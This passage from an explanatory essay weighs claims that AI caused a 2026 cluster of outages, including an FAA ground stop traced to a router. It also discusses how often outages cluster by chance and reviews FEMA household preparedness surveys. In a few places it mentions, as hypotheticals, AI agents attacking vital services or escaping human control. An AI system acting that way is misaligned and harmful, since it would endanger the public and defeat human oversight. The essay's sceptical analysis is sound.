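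Investigators and companies gave more ordinary explanations. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents. JPMorgan blamed an internal software bug. Mullin himself said the government's cybersecurity agency had told him the incidents were "all individually unrelated".

Investigators had still not established why such a routine installation overloaded the FAA's network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Neither the unexplained overload nor Mullin's confidence that there was no cyberattack is evidence of superintelligence, since software bugs and installation mistakes are far more common explanations than a cyberattack or a superintelligence.

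Even Mullin's theory was less dramatic than it sounded. He was describing coding tools that accidentally break old software, and Trump's order renaming AI meant that "SI" could refer to any AI program. But someone who heard that the government suspected superintelligence could easily have imagined something much closer to Amodei's swarm.

#### How alarm can misuse the outages

Some people saw a pattern in several failures that happened within five days. PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026) reports that friends of Vice President Vance asked him whether they should build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and that he told them no.

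Unrelated failures come in clusters more often than most people expect. Suppose outages big enough to make national news happen independently and about once a week on average, a rate invented for this example. The chance of four or more in a given week is about 2%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the year's 52 weeks is about 63%. A cluster may also look larger than it is if journalists pay more attention to small outages after a big one.

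The FAA had just introduced AI tools for managing air traffic, so people quickly blamed them for the ground stop. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* says AI could easily be ruled out. It adds that the failed network is not connected to the internet, so a remote attacker, human or AI, would have needed help from someone inside an FAA facility.

AI could still have contributed to some of the other failures. PJ Media cites industry experts who think companies are adding AI tools to complicated old systems too quickly, and JPMorgan's phrase "internal software bug" leaves open whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. Even if an AI wrote it, one bug would not show that AI makes software less reliable. If AI wrote 60% of a bank's code and made mistakes as often as people do, it would produce about 60% of the bugs. An investigator would need to compare error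 rates. A higher rate for AI would be a reason to test its code more carefully, but it would not show that AI agents are about to escape human control.

#### How dismissal can misuse them

Comic Sands' *Homeland Security Secretary Ripped After Offering Up Bizarre AI Theory* presented Mullin's remarks as a conspiracy theory and an excuse for government incompetence. Rejecting the theory is reasonable, since it comes from one anonymous contact and has no technical evidence behind it. A router grounded the flights, but that does not show that warnings about AI are baseless. Amodei had not predicted these outages, so finding an ordinary cause for them is almost no evidence about whether he is right.

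The failure matters even though its cause was ordinary. One installation at a remote site helped bring down a national service, partly because the FAA was still using routers from 2001 that it should have replaced in 2006. People who worry about AI attacks on vital services can fairly point to such weaknesses, as long as they don't claim that AI caused this failure. The FAA's separation from the internet limits the comparison with hospitals and banks, many of which lack that protection.

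The grounding fits both of Dillon's interpretations. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that every aircraft landed safely and that controllers kept some working radio frequencies and radar. That supports the view that the system held, and stopping departures was a deliberate precaution rather than luck. But controllers lost reliable equipment across most of the country, and two days later officials still did not know why. Someone who mentions only the safe landings or only the lost radar is choosing the interpretation that suits them.

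Repeated outages could gradually make people less careful. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who came through it without much damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too. Similarly, someone who has sat through several afternoon-long outages may assume that the next one will also be over by evening.

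### What households do to prepare

People who expected a long outage might store water, keep some cash or write down important phone numbers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asks Americans each year about their preparations for disasters in general. FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey* (2024) gives these results:

| Year | Believed they were prepared | Had taken three or more steps |
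|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 42% | 46% |
| 2018 | 52% | 57% |
| 2019 | 59% | 62% |
| 2020 | 51% | 68% |
| 2021 | 44% | 59% |
| 2022 | 45% | 55% |
| 2023 | 51% | 57% |

Between 2019 and 2020, the share who had taken at least three steps rose by six points while the share who felt prepared fell by eight, which shows that doing more does not always make people feel safer. The COVID-19 pandemic may explain both changes, since it gave people a reason to prepare and also showed them how unprepared they were, but these figures alone are not enough to confirm that.

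A summary of FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* says that most people had taken some steps to prepare, but few could last more than two weeks without water or power. Some did not know what to do or could not afford to do more.

These surveys are a poor measure of how seriously people take the danger from AI. A Florida family that stocks bottled water is probably preparing for hurricanes. A family with no supplies may be worried about AI but short of money, or may doubt that bottled water would help much. To connect preparation with belief, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely they think AI is to cut off their internet for two weeks within the next year, and what they have done to prepare for it.

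General preparations would also help only partly. Stored water is useful if an attack shuts down the water supply, but it won't help someone pay for food when card payments fail. American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness* reports that 72% of respondents to FEMA's 2024 survey expected help from people close to them, such as family. Relatives in another state can send money or offer a spare room after a hurricane, but in a nationwide internet outage they would have the same problem and might be hard to reach.
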